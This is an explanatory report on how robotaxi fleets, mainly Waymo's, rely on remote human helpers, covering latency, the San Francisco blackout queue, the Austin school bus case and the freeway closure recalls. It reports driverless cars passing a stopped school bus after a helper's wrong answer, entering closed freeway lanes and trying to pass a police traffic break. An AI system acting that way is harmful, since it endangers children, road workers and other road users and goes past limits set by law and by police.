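*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' answers, including those on latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and helper.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
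| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters less when the helper gives advice instead of driving. Sending a picture and receiving a reply takes about 0.3 seconds at Waymo's US centres and 0.5 seconds at those abroad. The delivery vehicle would travel 3 or 5 metres in that time, and 80 metres if a person took eight seconds to answer. Most of the delay therefore comes from the person, and the car has to check the advice against its current view wherever the helper is.

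The report's concern about training has more merit. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, so they may never have passed a test on US road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them on those rules, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex tasks to US staff.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility added that companies count requests differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number is not relevant to how well its software drives, because so many requests turn out to need no answer.

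There is something to this, since a routine check counts the same as a car stuck in a junction. But that is a reason to publish more detail, such as how many requests a helper answered, how many answers changed what the car did and how long the cars waited. Motional disclosed a little of this. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, after improvements to how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. (This is a share of all interactions, so it doesn't reveal whether the total fell.)

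Waymo's staffing puts only a loose upper limit on how often its cars get help. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 helpers working without a pause could give 1.4 million answers a week, or about one for every three miles the fleet drives. If 30 seconds is right, the true rate is lower, but it could be one answer every ten miles or one every thousand.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm its choice first, and these requests arrived faster than helpers could answer them. Some cars waited for replies in already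 jammed streets. Waymo later suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Before Waymo explained the jams, Smith suggested that the power cut might have disabled the mobile network, the cars might have rejected every suggestion their helpers made, or the company might have handled an overload of requests badly. Waymo's account points to an overload, but it doesn't include how many cars stopped or for how long.

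A rough calculation shows how such a queue grows. At 30 seconds a request, 70 helpers clear 140 requests a minute. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving through the blackout and each asks for help every five minutes. They send 200 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute at first. The growth then slows because waiting cars send no new requests. The queue levels off when 700 cars are driving and 300 are stopped, 70 of them with a helper and 230 in line. Each stop then lasts a little over two minutes.

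When the helpers are close to their capacity, small changes have large effects. If chaotic streets make each answer take 45 seconds, more than half the cars stand still. If each car asks for help only once every ten minutes, there is hardly any queue.

These numbers are only illustrative. The figure of 70 helpers dates from two months after the blackout. It covers every city and every type of task, so fewer people would have been free to answer questions about dark signals. They may also have needed much less than 30 seconds to answer each one.

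The overload happened because the cars were uncertain for the same reason, as a fleet of robots might be in the first snow of winter. If each of 3,000 cars needed help 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, about 30 would need it at any moment and hardly ever more than 50, so 70 helpers would be plenty. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same problem and request help at once. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will have far too few helpers on such a day.

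The confirmation requests also had a low value of information, because the cars already had a reasonable plan for a dark traffic light. With a two-minute queue, a car could block a junction while it waited for an answer, so most cars would have done better to go ahead without asking.

Waymo had introduced the checks during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update the training it gives police and fire crews.

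### The Austin school bus

The helpers in San Francisco were too slow. In Austin, Texas, a helper replied in time but gave the wrong answer, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there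 was no crash.

Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence, whether the pictures were out of date and why the car followed unsafe advice. The helper was in Novi, in the United States, so a missing US licence seems unlikely. Outdated pictures also seem unlikely, because Waymo's typical delay in the United States is 150 milliseconds and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove on. The preliminary report doesn't explain the helper's mistake.

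The car followed the advice, although all seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when a helper suggests a path, because its sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. The arrangement is weaker when the helper answers a question about something the car was unsure of, because the car then has much less reason to reject the answer.

The software could still have given its own evidence some weight. If it had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and helpers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, the chance after a "No" would still be about 16%, which is far too high to drive past children. A system trained by learning to defer would also account for how often helpers get this type of question wrong.

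The car also had little to gain from asking so soon. It had already stopped where the law required, and a bus picking up pupils usually leaves within a minute or two. A "No" would have saved only a short wait, and if it was wrong, the car could have hit a child. If the bus had been parked, the car could have asked after a few minutes.

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses the month before, for a different fault. Such a recall is usually a software update that the company reports to the regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars stopped correctly for a bus, then drove on because their software determined that they might be in the bus's way. The fault appeared after Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend. Waymo knew of 12 citations for it and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025. A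 week later, Topka emailed Waymo on behalf of NHTSA (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether it would suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, as the Austin school district had requested after counting 19 incidents.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's update was adequate, and that most of the school bus incidents happened after the company had installed it. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026.

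### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks on a freeway. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

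Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June with new software that was better at recognising work zones and slowed the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also gave its helpers more ways to assist a car that had entered a work zone.

The incidents continued in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

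Another car encountered a police "traffic break" on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Other drivers stayed behind the police, but the Waymo car tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had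 used them in five of its 13 operating areas. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle work zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers 4,488 vehicles and concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents and is still working on the remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind the second recall. A car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and the software apparently stopped treating the officer's last signal as valid. Waymo had already finished updating the cars on 6 November.

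### Whether the cars registered doubt

Remote assistance depends on the car sending a request. The next table shows which of these incidents involved any sign of uncertainty. It also includes a recall over flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| Incident | Sign of doubt | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | None in the recall report | The car stopped, then moved to get out of the bus's way |
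| Dark signals, December 2025 | Cars asked for confirmation | Helpers could not keep up |
| School bus, January 2026 | The car stopped and asked | The helper gave a wrong answer |
| Freeway work zones, April and May 2026 | None in the recall report | The software missed the closure or gave other hazards priority |
| Flooded lanes on faster roads, recall of May 2026 | The software detected a possible hazard | The car slowed but might not stop |
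| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | None mentioned by Waymo or the DMV | Waymo has not yet found a full remedy |

Only the dark traffic signals and the January school bus case clearly involved requests for help. Even those requests don't prove that the software had low confidence, since Waymo's cars also send them when they could proceed without help. The flood recall shows that detecting a hazard isn't enough if the planned response is too weak.

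The freeway incidents look more like the confident mistakes that uncertainty scores miss. If a car does not recognise a closure, nothing prompts its software to request help. If it recognises the closure but ranks another hazard higher, the fault is in planning, and an uncertainty score for perception would not reveal it. This is an inference from the causes given in the recall report. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the software's confidence and any requests for help in the seconds before each car entered a closed lane.

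### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo reports few serious crashes across its fleet. In its letter to Markey, the company states that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. The comparison covers the whole system, including its helpers, which is good evidence that remote assistance has not made the cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. Five other vehicles also broke the law at the bus stop in Austin.

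But a crash record leaves out much of what went wrong here. It doesn't include a car that blocks a junction during a power cut or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. An average over 127 million miles also reveals little about rare conditions. A fleet that drives one mile in 10,000 through freeway work zones could be far worse than a human driver there and still have an excellent record.

### Comparing the remedies

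Waymo responded to the blackout by having its cars make fewer checks. This shortens the queue, which almost disappears in the example above if each car asks half as often. But the checks were meant to catch mistakes. During the blackout, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. The November recall over hand signals suggests that this risk was real.

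The cars could also share answers. Once a helper has confirmed that the signals at a junction are out and no officer is there, the answer could apply to every car that arrives in the next few minutes. This would keep a human check and remove most requests. However, a single wrong answer would mislead all of those cars, and even a correct answer would become false as soon as an officer arrived.

Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, can reduce the harm a queue causes even though it doesn't shorten the queue. A car stopped in the middle of a junction may hold up dozens of others, whereas one at the kerb delays only its passenger. Smith suspects that the industry lacks good systems for ranking and reassigning requests when there are too many. Robotaxis also blocked one another in San Francisco, so helpers may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system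 treats each car separately. To prevent overload, Zoox can make fewer cars available for rides, bring in more helpers or pass requests to another centre when its helpers are too busy.

Unlike the measures above, a second opinion might have helped in Austin, where the helper had time to answer. With the invented figures used earlier, a second independent "No" would reduce the chance of active signals from 16% to about 0.4%. But two people who look at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so the second helper should see a different camera view and not know the first answer. Second opinions also add to the workload, so a company could limit them to cases where the helper's answer contradicts the car's own estimate and would lead the car to do something riskier, such as driving past a bus.

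Cars can also wait somewhere safe. Interiano writes that if nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars typically stop or drive very slowly while they wait for help, and they remain in a minimal risk condition if the helper can't solve the problem. Waymo designs its cars to look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. In San Francisco, a long queue for help affected cars much as a lost connection would, and pulling over sooner would have kept more of them out of the way.

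This seems the most useful of the remedies, because it works even when the helpers are busy, the network is down or the car rejects their advice. It still requires kerb space, which may be hard to find for 300 cars at once. A car also has to decide before it enters the junction, because if it stops in the middle to ask about a dark signal, it is already in the way. On a freeway, there may be no shoulder to wait on.

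All of these remedies work only if the car detects a problem. To keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, Waymo needs information from outside the car, such as road agencies' schedules of planned works. Its summer recall included measures to identify planned work zones in advance, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Schedules also can't include emergency closures or police traffic breaks. For now, Waymo keeps its driverless cars off freeways, and any cars it tests there have a trained human on board.
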